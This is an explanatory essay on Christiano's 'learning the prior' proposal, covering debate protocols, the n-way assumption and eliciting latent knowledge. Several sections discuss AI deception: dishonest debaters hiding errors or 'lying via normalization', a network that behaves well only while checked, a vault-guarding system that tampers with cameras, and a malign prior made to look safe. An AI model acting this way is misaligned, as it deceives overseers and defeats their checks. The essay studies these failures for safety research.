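*Notes on Learning the Prior* points to an experiment that did almost exactly this, by Bowman and colleagues in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. The intermediate sentences were nearly always grammatical and often stayed on the same topic as their neighbours. In one sequence, though, the model went directly from a sentence saying that the speaker can't do something to one saying that the speaker can. If $Z$ contained both, $P(Z)$ would be zero. Irving would probably attach a probability to each claim, which would avoid outright contradictions but make $Z$ as a whole harder to judge. The steps also can't get arbitrarily small, because the number of sentences of a given length is finite.

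When $Z$ is a long chain of related claims, $P(Z)$ is also very sensitive to small errors in the probability of each step. Suppose that $Z$ consists of 1,000 claims, each a near-paraphrase of the one before. The first has a probability of 0.9, and each later one has a probability of 0.9999 if the claim just before it is true, whether or not the earlier ones are. All 1,000 are then true with probability $0.9 \times 0.9999^{999}$, or about 0.81. If the probability for each step is 0.999, the result is about 0.33. Few people could tell whether one near-paraphrase implies the next with a probability of 0.999 or 0.9999.

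### The n-way assumption

The chain does have one helpful property, which is that we can calculate $P(Z)$ without considering more than two claims at a time:

$$P(Z) = P(z_1)\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{P(z_i \text{ and } z_{i+1})}{P(z_i)}.$$

Irving hopes that something similar holds more generally. His n-way assumption is that $P(Z)$ can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of $n$ claims, for some manageable $n$. He doesn't say how to compute it, and admits that he is only giving a rough outline of the idea.

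He had first considered assuming that each claim is independent of all the others once a few of its neighbours are known, but decided that interpolation rules this out. That conclusion seems hasty, because in the chain above any claim is independent of the rest given the two beside it, even though long stretches of the chain are closely related. But real sentences can vary in many directions at once, so a claim would have far more than two neighbours.

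Taken literally, the n-way assumption is false. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this for $n = 2$ with one roll of a four-sided die. Each claim says that the result is one of two numbers:

| The three claims | Each claim | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first row, a roll of 1 makes all three claims true. In the second, any two of the claims can be true on the same roll, but no roll makes all three true. Any formula that uses only the probabilities of single claims and pairs gives the same answer for both rows, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

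Ordinary claims can behave like the second row. Suppose $Z$ includes three claims about a photo album: it contains a husky, every husky in it is standing on snow, and none of its photographs show snow. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so a judge who read $Z$ two claims at a time would miss the contradiction.

Counterexamples still exist for larger $n$, but they are longer. For example, suppose ten fair coins are tossed. There is one claim for each coin, that it landed heads, and an eleventh claim that the number of heads is even. Any ten of the eleven claims have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024, and so do all eleven, because ten is even. If the eleventh claim is instead that the number of heads is odd, any ten claims still have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024, but all eleven have a joint probability of zero.

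The assumption might still be a good enough approximation, but someone could exploit the cases where it fails. For the second row of the table, a dishonest debater could cite the pairwise probabilities of 1/4 as evidence that all three claims together have probability 1/4. Irving notes that people already mislead each other in the opposite direction by presenting related claims as if they were independent, so that the whole set looks improbable.

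Shah expected that more intelligent systems, which can search through more arguments, would eventually find misleading ones of this kind. He thought this might not be a problem if such arguments didn't exist or could be blocked, if a slightly wrong prior didn't matter, or if engineers could increase $n$ as the systems became more capable. But a slightly wrong prior would matter in the husky example, where an error of 7 nats reverses the result.

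Irving favoured a weaker version of the first, though he also thought the whole scheme might not work. He argued that an assumption can be slightly false without giving a clever opponent anything to exploit. Computers round numbers, for example, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove a limit on the resulting error, and even the cleverest opponent can't find an input whose error exceeds it. With a similar limit for $P(Z)$, engineers would know how large a safety margin they need. To prove one, researchers would first have to understand how the n-way assumption fails, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* proposes starting by classifying the counterexamples.

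### Computing the prior by debate

Shah suggested that two models could debate the value of $P(Z)$ by splitting the text repeatedly. Probability theory allows this without any assumption about dependence, because

$$P(Z) = P(Z_1)\,P(Z_2 \mid Z_1)$$

for any two halves $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. In his example, one debater says that $P(Z)$ is $10^{-30}$, made up of $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. The other says that the second figure should be $10^{-11}$, for a total of $10^{-24}$. They agree about the first half, so they split the second, and continue until they disagree about one sentence. The judge then has to decide only how probable that sentence is.

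Irving replied that this seems to rely on the n-way assumption with $n = 2$, since the human looks at only one or two sentences and the debaters do everything else. Shah disagreed, saying that the last question is how probable the sentence is given the rest of $Z$. Nobody can answer that at a glance, so the debate would continue. Each side could quote relevant passages from $Z$, as they could from a large reference work in a debate about any other question. He asked why this would be possible for ordinary questions if it is impossible here.

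Irving answered that people can check debates about some questions and not others. Neither he nor Shah could say what the transcript of such a debate would look like. Irving had thought about it longer, and took his failure to find a workable format as some evidence that there might not be one.

Shah is right that the splitting assumes nothing, but the last step is still difficult, and quotation solves it only if a few passages contain everything relevant. In the example of the eleven claims about coins, the other ten together determine whether a particular coin landed heads, but a judge who has seen only nine of those ten should still say 50%. If a debater can quote at most nine claims, an honest debater can't show the judge the right answer.

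The last question may also be too fine for human judgment. Suppose the second half of Shah's text has 1,000 sentences and the disagreement is spread evenly over them. After about ten more splits, the debaters reach a single sentence, to which one gives a probability of 0.962 and the other 0.975. The judge must say which is closer, although the debaters' probabilities for the whole second half differ by a factor of a million. Irving doubts that people can give well-calibrated probabilities even for single statements.

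### What later work on debate implies

The amount a judge has to read is probably not the obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit with $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to inspect at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of a debate about it. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. One debater writes the output of every gate, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that gate. This supports Shah's idea of narrowing a huge dispute to one small point. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each step is definitely right or wrong, which isn't true of a person's estimate of how probable a sentence is given a whole library.

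Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes obfuscated arguments possible, a problem Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. For example, fast tests can show whether a large number is prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A debater who falsely says that a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. A debater could similarly hide an inflated estimate of $P(Z)$ among thousands of smaller estimates.

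*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that reduce the problem. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into $q$ subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is, and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the mistake, the estimator wins.

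This protocol accounts for dependence among only a few claims at a time. There are $2^q$ combinations of $q$ subclaims, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 10 billion for ten. When the debate moves on to one subclaim, it carries forward only that subclaim's own probability, not how it depends on the others.

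An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) connects stability to sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few errors can overturn a conclusion. Suppose that a claim is true if most studies support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is in fact false, the debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies. An opponent who checks one of the supposedly favourable studies at random then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, and the sensitivity is 4. If the conclusion requires all of $n$ claims to be true, one false claim is enough to overturn it, and the sensitivity is $n$.

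$Z$ as a whole is a conclusion of the second kind. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and there are $d$ rounds of splitting, a reliable check needs a number of human judgments roughly proportional to $\rho^d$. For a million claims split into tens six times, with $\rho = 10$, that is $10^6$, so splitting saves almost nothing over reading every claim. The limit applies when the only way to learn about the claims is to ask for human judgments on them, so it doesn't cover the case where an opponent already knows which claim is false and can point to it.

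Their theorem concerns whether a set of claims is true, not how probable it is. The two questions coincide if people would be certain about each claim once they considered it, so estimating $P(Z)$ is unlikely to be easier in general than judging whether $Z$ is true. Scoring $Z$ on the share of its claims that are true would make the judgment much more stable, but that score would not be the probability used in Bayes' rule.

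Each mistake by the judge may also lead to several by the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from a judge's verdicts and never see the true answers. For any constant $d$ above 1, the paper constructs a problem on which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to $dk$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answers, $k$ wrong answers add little more than $k$ mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that judging $P(Z)$ is one of them. Still, the judge in Shah's debate would have to make the kind of close call that people often get wrong.

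Experiments so far provide little evidence on this question. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive results for debate come from tests in which the judge could not see the reference material. Because the debaters can quote whatever is relevant, such tests are much more like using $Z$ to answer a question than like judging how probable all of the material is.

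### Lying via normalization

The probabilities of all the possible alternatives have to add up to 1, which is called normalization. Irving describes a way of cheating that exploits this, which he calls "lie via normalization". He imagines a loop of statements, each similar to the next, that is so long that any one debate can cover only a small part of it. A dishonest model could give a high probability to whichever part is under discussion. Its answers would be consistent within each debate but impossible taken together.

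Suppose a model is asked, for each day of next year, how likely that day is to be the wettest of the year in a certain city, and it answers 1% every time. Its answers add up to 365%. Only one day can be the wettest, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, an average of about 0.27% per day. Yet 1% would seem reasonable in a debate about early March, where the model could defend its figure by pointing out that the neighbouring days are just as likely.

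Irving began his notes thinking that the best version of Christiano's scheme might be just a form of debate. This example changed his mind, because a scheme that really estimated $P(Z)$ would have to check the total. He suggests sampling statements from all around the loop. If 50 days chosen at random had an average probability of 1%, engineers would know that the model's answers were too high and could train it to lower them. Sampling would detect an evenly spread excess even if the loop were too long for anyone to list. It would work less well if the excess were concentrated in a few statements out of trillions, because a random sample would probably miss them.

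### Consistency across debates

A model can also contradict itself across separate questions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Suppose government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could recommend the stimulus to one person and the higher minimum wage to another, and justify them with contradictory claims about supply.

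Existing debate rules would not expose this. They allow cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of its opponent that can't communicate, then cites any contradictions. But all the copies are in the same debate. Hubinger proposes also letting a debater cite what the opposing model would have said if asked a different question. He calls this "cross-examination of the zeroth debater", because the debater is questioning the model as it was before it saw the current question. In a debate about stimulus, a debater could then quote the opposing model's answer on the minimum wage.

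The check works well for this example because two short answers are enough to reveal the contradiction. In the rainfall example, the judge would need to see 101 answers of 1% to be certain that the total is more than 100%, or else trust a summary of a random sample. Hubinger acknowledges that his check can't correct an inconsistency spread over too many answers to show to a person. The check therefore also depends on something like the n-way assumption. He suggests that transcripts could link to further material so that a judge could explore more than fits on the page, but he says the practical value of this is very unclear.

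In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said that better tools for reading a network's internal workings would not remove the difficulty. If part of what the network knows is statistical, he didn't see how people could understand it without some simplifying assumption. He saw two ways to proceed safely. Probabilities based on an n-way assumption might differ from the network's own by less than the available safety margins, or researchers might find a way to make a model act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

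## What can still go wrong if the human prior is learned?

Suppose the search finds the best $Z$ and people can judge how plausible it is. The final network should then answer the questions in $D^*$ roughly as people would after learning everything useful in $D$. Some of those answers could still be wrong, and a few could be dangerous.

### Are people's priors good enough?

A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are really bad at assigning priors, even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Judging a whole library of claims at once is harder still. Barnes replied that nobody has a better source of priors than the best judgment of people helped by amplification. If those people think a network's prior is better than their own, they can use the network's, so in theory the scheme should never do worse than relying on the network. Another reply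 was that science works mainly by collecting data and measuring how well theories fit. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit equally well, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

Data can correct a poor prior, but not if the competing rules agree on all of $D$ and differ only on $D^*$, as the husky and snow rules did. A common misconception could then determine every answer on $D^*$, and more data like $D$ wouldn't correct it.

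Deferring to the network helps only if people can tell when its prior is better than theirs. People with a misconception usually don't know they have it, so they have no reason to defer. If people deferred on everything, the answers to $D^*$ would again depend on the network's inductive bias. Barnes's reply therefore shows that people have no other prior they would judge better, but it doesn't show that the one they choose is accurate.

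### The imitator's own prior

The network that imitates people also has an inductive bias. Christiano replied to this objection that the network only has to answer IID questions, while people apply what they learn from $D$ to $D^*$.

This answers the objection for typical questions. Suppose people check 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.03% or more, they would find none at most about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. But if the full set has a million questions, a rate just under 0.03% would still mean nearly 300 wrong answers among the 990,000 they didn't check.

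Random checks are even less informative about questions chosen to cause an error. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that the network mislabels them. Christiano said that a classifier trained by his method would have the same weakness. Ordinary image classifiers already imitate human labels, and they are still vulnerable. He also acknowledged that in practice the questions will change between training and use, so the two sets will never be exactly IID.

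The models that help people use a very large $Z$ could bring back the original problem. If they were trained to help with $D$ and then used on $D^*$, their inductive biases would affect the new answers. Christiano said engineers should train the models on both sets together, or train separate models for each set.

The remaining concern is that parts of $Z$ itself may matter only for $D^*$. A question about next year might depend on a page of the library that no question in $D$ required. Christiano argued that the assistants judging $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ would have an incentive to open such a page during training, because it would show that $Z$ was more complicated than necessary. His argument depends on their finding the page in an enormous text.

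### Failures too rare to see

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, questioned whether IID questions are enough even when nothing changes between training and use. He imagined a network trained on $N$ human answers and then used on $10N$ more questions from the same pool. Training questions can't be distinguished from later ones, but the network could still give a catastrophic answer at random, with probability $1/(10N)$ on each question.

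If $N$ is 10,000, that is one answer in 100,000. The chance that no catastrophic answer appears in 10,000 training questions is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90,$$

and the chance of at least one in the next 100,000 answers is about 63%. The network therefore has about a 57% chance of getting through training cleanly and then causing a catastrophe. Engineers would have to check about 300,000 answers, three times as many as they planned to use, for a 95% chance of seeing one. Log loss would hardly discourage the behaviour either. Moving a probability of one in 100,000 away from the correct answers adds only about 0.1 nats to the total loss over the whole training set.

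Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only average quality, and that engineers need another way to handle failures too rare to appear in training. He regards this as a separate problem. One possible remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that make a network fail and then train it on them. This works only if someone can recognise a failure. Christiano said that without a method like his, people wouldn't know which answers were bad, and the network might not behave well even on average. His method would leave them with an ordinary problem of robustness. Barnes similarly said that people would need to worry only about rare or random failures, not that every answer they couldn't check might be misleading.

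This is progress, but its value depends on the stakes. An error rate of one in 100,000 would be excellent for labelling dogs, but it might be unacceptable if the network's answers controlled a power station, because an average counts a catastrophic error the same as a harmless one.

### Random sampling or the ability to check?

Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo that a network trained on a finite number of examples could still sometimes deceive people. He also argued that the training questions don't have to resemble the later ones, as long as people can check the later answers. For each new answer, engineers could decide at random whether to compare it with the correct one.

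A network trained on questions from 2026 might recognise questions from 2027 by their dates and answer them differently. If 5% of its answers to 10,000 new questions were bad, and people checked a random 1% of the answers, they would have about a 0.6% chance of missing every bad one. The check works because the network can detect which year a question comes from but not whether people will check its answer.

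A critic replied that this is just a validation set, the standard set of examples held back from training to test a model. Random selection makes the checked and unchecked answers IID, so the guarantee still comes from IID sampling. Hubinger thought the change was useful anyway, because only the checked and unchecked answers have to be IID, and the training data can differ from both. He also suggested that the model could justify its answer, so that nobody would have to work out the correct one independently. If the justification convinced people that a full check would give the same answer, it would be as good as the check.

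The critic is right about the mathematics, but Hubinger's version explains why a learned human prior would be useful. A person with $Z$ can answer any question in $D^*$, so there is always a human answer to compare with the network's. Accepting justifications would allow many more checks, but people might be persuaded by a false one. If an answer could cause a disaster, it also has to be checked before anyone acts on it, and checking every such answer would remove much of the reason for having a network.

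### A network with aims of its own

The scheme rewards a network for generalizing as people would, but an agent with its own aims could imitate people as long as they were checking, just as it could make good forecasts. Even with a better prior over the answers to $D^*$, the networks still come from ordinary training, with its ordinary inductive bias.

One commenter on Christiano's post asked how engineers could learn a prior they knew to be safe if they started from one that might be malign. An agent able to influence a network through its implicit prior would have every reason to influence the learned prior too. The commenter thought engineers could succeed only if the network was too weak to hide anything in the prior it helped to learn, or if people understood the network well enough to verify that the prior was safe. But a capable agent would also try to make the prior look safe to the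 tools people used to check it.

Human checks would limit what such an agent could do, because people keep correcting the networks' scores during the search. The agent would have to stick to parts of $Z$ that people never examined, or to a few answers that they didn't check. The guarantee about average quality doesn't cover these cases.

### Would anyone use it?

A safe method gives little protection if an unsafe one works much better. *Notes on Learning the Prior* distinguishes the efficiency of the training procedure from the quality of the final answers. The final network imitates people who have $Z$, so its answers can be no better than theirs on average. If $Z$ leaves out something that a network fitted directly to $D$ would have learned, the final network lacks it too.

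The network $f$ may also be harder to train than one fitted directly to the dog photographs, which only has to predict the breed, $y$. $f$ has to predict what a person would say about a photograph $x$ after accepting a guidebook $Z$, so it must recognise whatever features the guidebook mentions, interpret the text, and reproduce people's mistakes in applying it. If the guidebook says that a breed has "fairly short" ears, $f$ has to learn which ears people would describe that way, even if the breed is obvious from the texture of the coat. The extra work may be modest, since $f$ has to be accurate only for guidebooks close to the current one, but those guidebooks change as the search proceeds.

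Letting model assistants consult $D$ directly, without $Z$, wouldn't avoid the problem. Christiano pointed out that the assistants would still have to draw conclusions from $D$, and those conclusions would have to be at least as useful as what a network learns from it. He added that this also matters for safety, because a group of people and assistants that uses evidence poorly is as vulnerable as a system with a poor prior to takeover by a better inner predictor.

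Barnes also says that capability and safety problems are hard to separate. Without $Z$, people who didn't want to go through $D$ again for every question could either refuse to rely on the model's answers, which would make the model less useful, or hope they were correct, which would make it less safe.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to get a model to report what it knows about things that people can't see. It describes a failure that could occur even if imitative generalization worked as intended and people had all the help they needed.

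It describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The system must take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, but people watching the video see nothing wrong.

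Engineers could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano's intended and instrumental policies would do equally well on those cases. The report calls the intended policy a direct translator. It calls the instrumental policy a human simulator, because that policy works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

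The two give different answers when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for training data on which the human simulator would make mistakes. One idea is to have people use AI assistants to study the vault until they understand it as well as the predictor does. But getting this knowledge through ordinary science might take many more resources than fitting a network. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than training one that only predicts the folded shape.

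Imitative generalization might avoid this drawback. In the report's simplified version, the person and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show how each variable's probabilities depend on others. A person's net might include variables for the diamond, the robber and the camera. Here $Z$ is a change to that net. For example, it might add a fact about transistors that explains how a harmless-looking series of commands can corrupt the camera's memory. People who adopted this change could recognise the attack and label the video correctly, while a reporter that simulated their earlier beliefs would get it wrong.

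In the counterexample, the best net may not represent the diamond at all. It might describe the vault in terms that have no simple connection with familiar objects and still predict every video. People could then use the net to forecast what the camera will show, but not to tell whether the diamond is safe.

The objective favours the old concepts only through people's prior. A tiny advantage for new concepts on each of a billion videos could outweigh that prior, as with the shortcut of copying a network's output. The net might also keep the old names but change what they mean, which could be worse if nobody noticed. For example, a variable called "diamond present" could come to mean that the camera shows a diamond. That would fit the videos perfectly, but after a theft, people who relied on the variable would report that the diamond was safe.

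The dog photographs are an easier case because $D$ contains the breed names people want to know, so any $Z$ with a good score has to help people work out those names. In the vault, $D$ contains videos, while people want to know about the diamond. They could label the cases they were sure of, but a net that tracked what people believe would also fit those labels.

### Can people translate the best model?

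Christiano and colleagues don't think the counterexample ends the search for a solution, because people may be able to understand a net they could never have discovered. They compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe, the computing power to run it, and a program that turns it into video. Finding the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but watching it run might let people match its parts to familiar objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it.

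Some matches would be easy to recognise. If a net has a variable for what is at each position in space, a person can find the diamond by searching through the positions. But Christiano and colleagues want a method for recognising the right match in any net, and they don't have one. People would again have a model that makes excellent predictions but not know how to get information from it about the things they care about. Training a reporter in the obvious way could produce the human simulator again.

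They want a method that works however a model reasons, so they reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure. The counterexample therefore shows that imitative generalization isn't guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of how often it would fail. They think a model is unlikely to understand the vault purely in terms of atoms, and such an orderly way of thinking might be fairly easy to translate into human concepts. They worry more that a model would think in a messy mixture of patterns for which people have no concepts. Parts of large language models are already hard to interpret, but these models may still think mostly in human concepts that researchers haven't yet identified in them.

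One suggestion is to combine imitative generalization with a penalty on reporters that use a lot of computation, since looking up the diamond in the predictor's state might be quicker than simulating a person. But the fastest reporter might mix honest lookups with shortcuts, such as stopping as soon as it found that people would believe the diamond was safe. Instead of training such a reporter directly, engineers could search for the notes that help people answer the training questions fastest. Those notes should explain both the honest lookup and the shortcuts, so people could later use the lookup alone.

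Christiano and colleagues put the chance below 50% that they could improve the penalties enough for the best reporter to rely on honest lookups at all. Writing the notes in a form people can use might also take more resources than building the same tricks into a network.

### A proof about feedback

A related limit applies even if people and the model share all their concepts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents the problem as a causal diagram that includes the model's answers and the score it receives for them. The developers can base the score only on what they observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the correct value. A sufficiently capable model with enough information will be honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising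 way to train honesty.

One example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict what the engineer would say, and so approve code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, then under some technical conditions every model that earns the highest possible score in all circumstances will copy the evaluator, mistakes included. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that copies the evaluator. The second result assumes that the training method does not favor any of the models that are equally capable on the training data.

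The proofs assume that the developers and the model use the same variables, so they don't cover the counterexample of the missing diamond. They formalize the danger of the human simulator. In Christiano's scheme, though, the final network is supposed to copy a human evaluator who has $Z$. This is harmless as long as $Z$ leads the evaluator to the truth. If $Z$ gave people all of a predictor's knowledge in familiar terms, the evaluator would make fewer mistakes for the network to copy. But the best $Z$ can't do this if it has no variable for the diamond.

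The second result also shows only that training may produce a dishonest model, not how likely this is. Because of its inductive bias, real training favours some models over others that give the same answers. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee based on feedback alone, but some training method might still favour honest models for a reason other than their answers. The penalty on slow reporters was an attempt to find such a method.

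## Which parts of the proposal have been tested?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of Christiano's full scheme. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes described it in 2021 as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In 2026, a reader commenting on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll, noticed that it resembled imitative generalization but knew of no experiments on the scheme itself. Researchers with other aims have tested some parts of the scheme. They have fitted priors over written rules to people's judgments, and they have improved language models by rewriting the models' instructions instead of changing their weights.

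### Searching for rules in words

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a learner whose hypotheses are English sentences. A language model reads a few examples of a hidden rule and proposes up to about a hundred candidates, such as "powers of two". A language model also translates each candidate into a short program that determines which cases the candidate covers. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to the candidates to make predictions.

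Ellis first used the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and rate how likely other numbers are to follow it. The learner assumes that the examples are random draws from the numbers between 1 and 100 that fit the rule, apart from occasional errors. That range contains 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so the example 16 is about 7 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 together are about 2,600 times as probable. The rule "97 and 16" covers only two numbers, so it gives the single example 16 a higher probability than either of those rules does, and only the prior makes the rule implausible.

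Ellis compared two priors. One was the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the sentence stating the rule. The other came from people's ratings. A small network converts each sentence $C$ into 384 numbers, $\phi(C)$, that represent its meaning, and the prior is

$$p_\theta(C) \propto \exp\bigl(\theta \cdot \phi(C)\bigr).$$

Ellis chose the weights $\theta$ to maximize

$$\sum \bigl[\,r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\bigr],$$

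where the sum runs over all the cases that people rated, $r$ is their average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the learner's probability that the case follows the rule. Each term is highest when $p$ equals $r$.

With this method, nobody has to say how plausible a rule is. Suppose "powers of two" and "even numbers" are the only candidates, and people who have seen 16 give 24 a 20% chance of following the rule. Since 24 is even but not a power of two, they must give "even numbers" a posterior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The example 16 was about 7 times as likely under "powers of two", so their prior odds must have been about 1.8 to 1 in favour of "even numbers". Barnes would instead ask people to compare two texts directly. Ellis's method avoids that difficult judgment, but it can't distinguish between rules that agree on every case people rated.

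With 50 to 100 proposed rules, the fitted prior very closely predicted ratings that Ellis had not used to fit it. The ordinary language model's prior gave a decent fit. An earlier system, which wrote its rules in a specialised programming language, did worse even with 10,000 rules. The fit was also poor when the language model proposed rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to guess. The ratings were averages over only eight people, so this test provides little evidence about how much people differ.

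A larger test used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 rules about coloured shapes. In each round they saw up to five objects, picked the ones they thought belonged to a hidden category, and then found out which did. Some rules, such as "green triangles", concerned single objects, while others compared the objects in a group. Ellis modelled the first 15 rounds. With 100 new proposals per round, the learner explained 81% of the variance in people's answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. A rival method that built rules from 28 hand-picked logical components fitted people's answers somewhat less well, despite making about a billion search steps.

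The fitted prior was essential in this test because the ordinary language model's prior depended too much on how a rule was worded. The fitted prior could respond to what the rule meant. Irving's paraphrases of the husky rule raise a similar difficulty, since a judge of $Z$ also has to recognise when different sentences make the same claim.

The learner also reproduced some human mistakes. One rule picked out the largest object in a group, but only if it was blue. Both people and the learner seem to have learned the rule as "the largest blue object", which gives a different answer if the largest object is red. When Ellis fitted the learner's prior to the correct answers instead of people's answers, the learner became slightly more accurate than people but matched them less well.

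Ellis also tested whether the fitted prior would work for new rules. Sixteen new participants learned to pick out the shapes with the most common colour in a group, or the least common. Using the earlier prior, the learner correctly predicted that people would learn the first rule after two rounds. It predicted four rounds for the second, but people needed three. The rival method couldn't express either rule with its 28 components.

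This is good evidence that a learner can generalize much as people do by combining a prior fitted to human judgments with a search over sentences. It is limited evidence about Christiano's scheme, because each hypothesis was one short sentence, a program applied it instead of a person, and the experimenters knew the right answer for every shape. Ellis says it is unclear whether the approach can scale to complex systems of rules.

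### Could a language model replace people's judgments?

Ellis's results suggest that the language models of 2023 did not already have roughly the same prior as people. If they had, there would be less need to collect human judgments, which is slow. In both tests, the ordinary language model's prior matched people less well than the fitted one. GPT-4's answers were also quite unlike people's when Ellis asked it directly whether a number followed the hidden rule. This doesn't make its answers wrong, because the Number Game has no correct answer. But GPT-4 was also less accurate than Ellis's learner on the shapes, which do have correct answers.

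Newer models are much better at finding rules, but their priors can still differ from people's. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, including Ellis, 2026) compared language models with 100 children aged 7 to 10 from an earlier study. The children had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. Each box had a colour and one or more copies of a single shape, and each key had a colour and either a number or a shape. To open a box, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, but a teacher in a video said that keys open boxes of the same colour. The teacher demonstrated this with the red key, which opened the red box only because the key had a 1 on it and the box had one moon. The right key also sometimes failed to turn.

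Two thirds of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15% went on to apply the number rule to pictures of new boxes. So a learner can succeed at every task it is given without finding the rule that would let it generalize.

To explain the children's behaviour, Qin and colleagues built a Bayesian model that keeps a few hypotheses, generates new ones as it goes and allows for unreliable keys. The version that fitted best gave the number rule a prior of about 2%. Suppose a child gives the colour rule a prior of 90% and thinks the right key works only half the time. The odds start at 45 to 1 in favour of the colour rule over the number rule. If the purple key then fails to open the purple box, the odds halve, because the key would fail half the time under the colour rule and every time under the number rule. The number rule would overtake after six such failures, whereas a child who trusted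 the keys completely would reject the colour rule after one.

The team then had three language models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, write hypotheses as short programs and revise them after each attempt. The models always started with the teacher's colour rule, whereas 21 of the 100 children first tried a key that didn't match the box's colour. Over the whole task, the models mostly proposed rules about colour, shape and number, and never suggested more unusual ones, such as a rule that changes after ten attempts. Qin and colleagues call this "a fairly restrictive prior over hypotheses".

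The narrow prior helped in this task because the true rule was simple. GPT-5.2 could open all the boxes while considering only one hypothesis at a time, although DeepSeek V3.2 never found the number rule, even with reliable keys and a full description of the boxes. If the true rule had been unusual, the same narrowness could have been a serious handicap, because a hypothesis that the model never proposes effectively has no prior weight.

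The comparison has several weaknesses. The prompt gave the models the teacher's instruction as a starting point, so their first guesses may reflect that instruction more than their prior. A child's first choice of key may also have been careless rather than based on a different hypothesis. The earlier study was already public, so the models could have seen the task in training, though Qin and colleagues point out that the models tried simpler rules before finding the true one.

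Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a language model's plausibility judgments match people's. If engineers used a model to estimate $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ without checking it against human judgments, they could end up with the kind of unexamined prior that Christiano wanted to replace. Neither Ellis nor Qin and colleagues compared a model's prior with experts' priors, or had models judge a text longer than a short rule or program.

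### Optimizing a prompt instead of weights

Ellis's learner samples complete rules and keeps the ones that fit. This can work when a rule is one sentence long. If each proposal has a 3% chance of being right, a hundred proposals will include the right one about 95% of the time. But if $Z$ needed ten independent sentences, each with a 3% chance, the chance of getting them all right in one draw would be less than one in a million billion, so a search for a longer text has to improve it gradually.

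Prompt optimization does this for the instructions that a language model receives before each task, known as the system prompt. In the method called GEPA, a second language model, the optimizer, revises the prompt:

1. The first model attempts many training examples using the current prompt.
2. A reward function scores its answers.
3. The optimizer reads the examples, answers and scores, and writes a new prompt.
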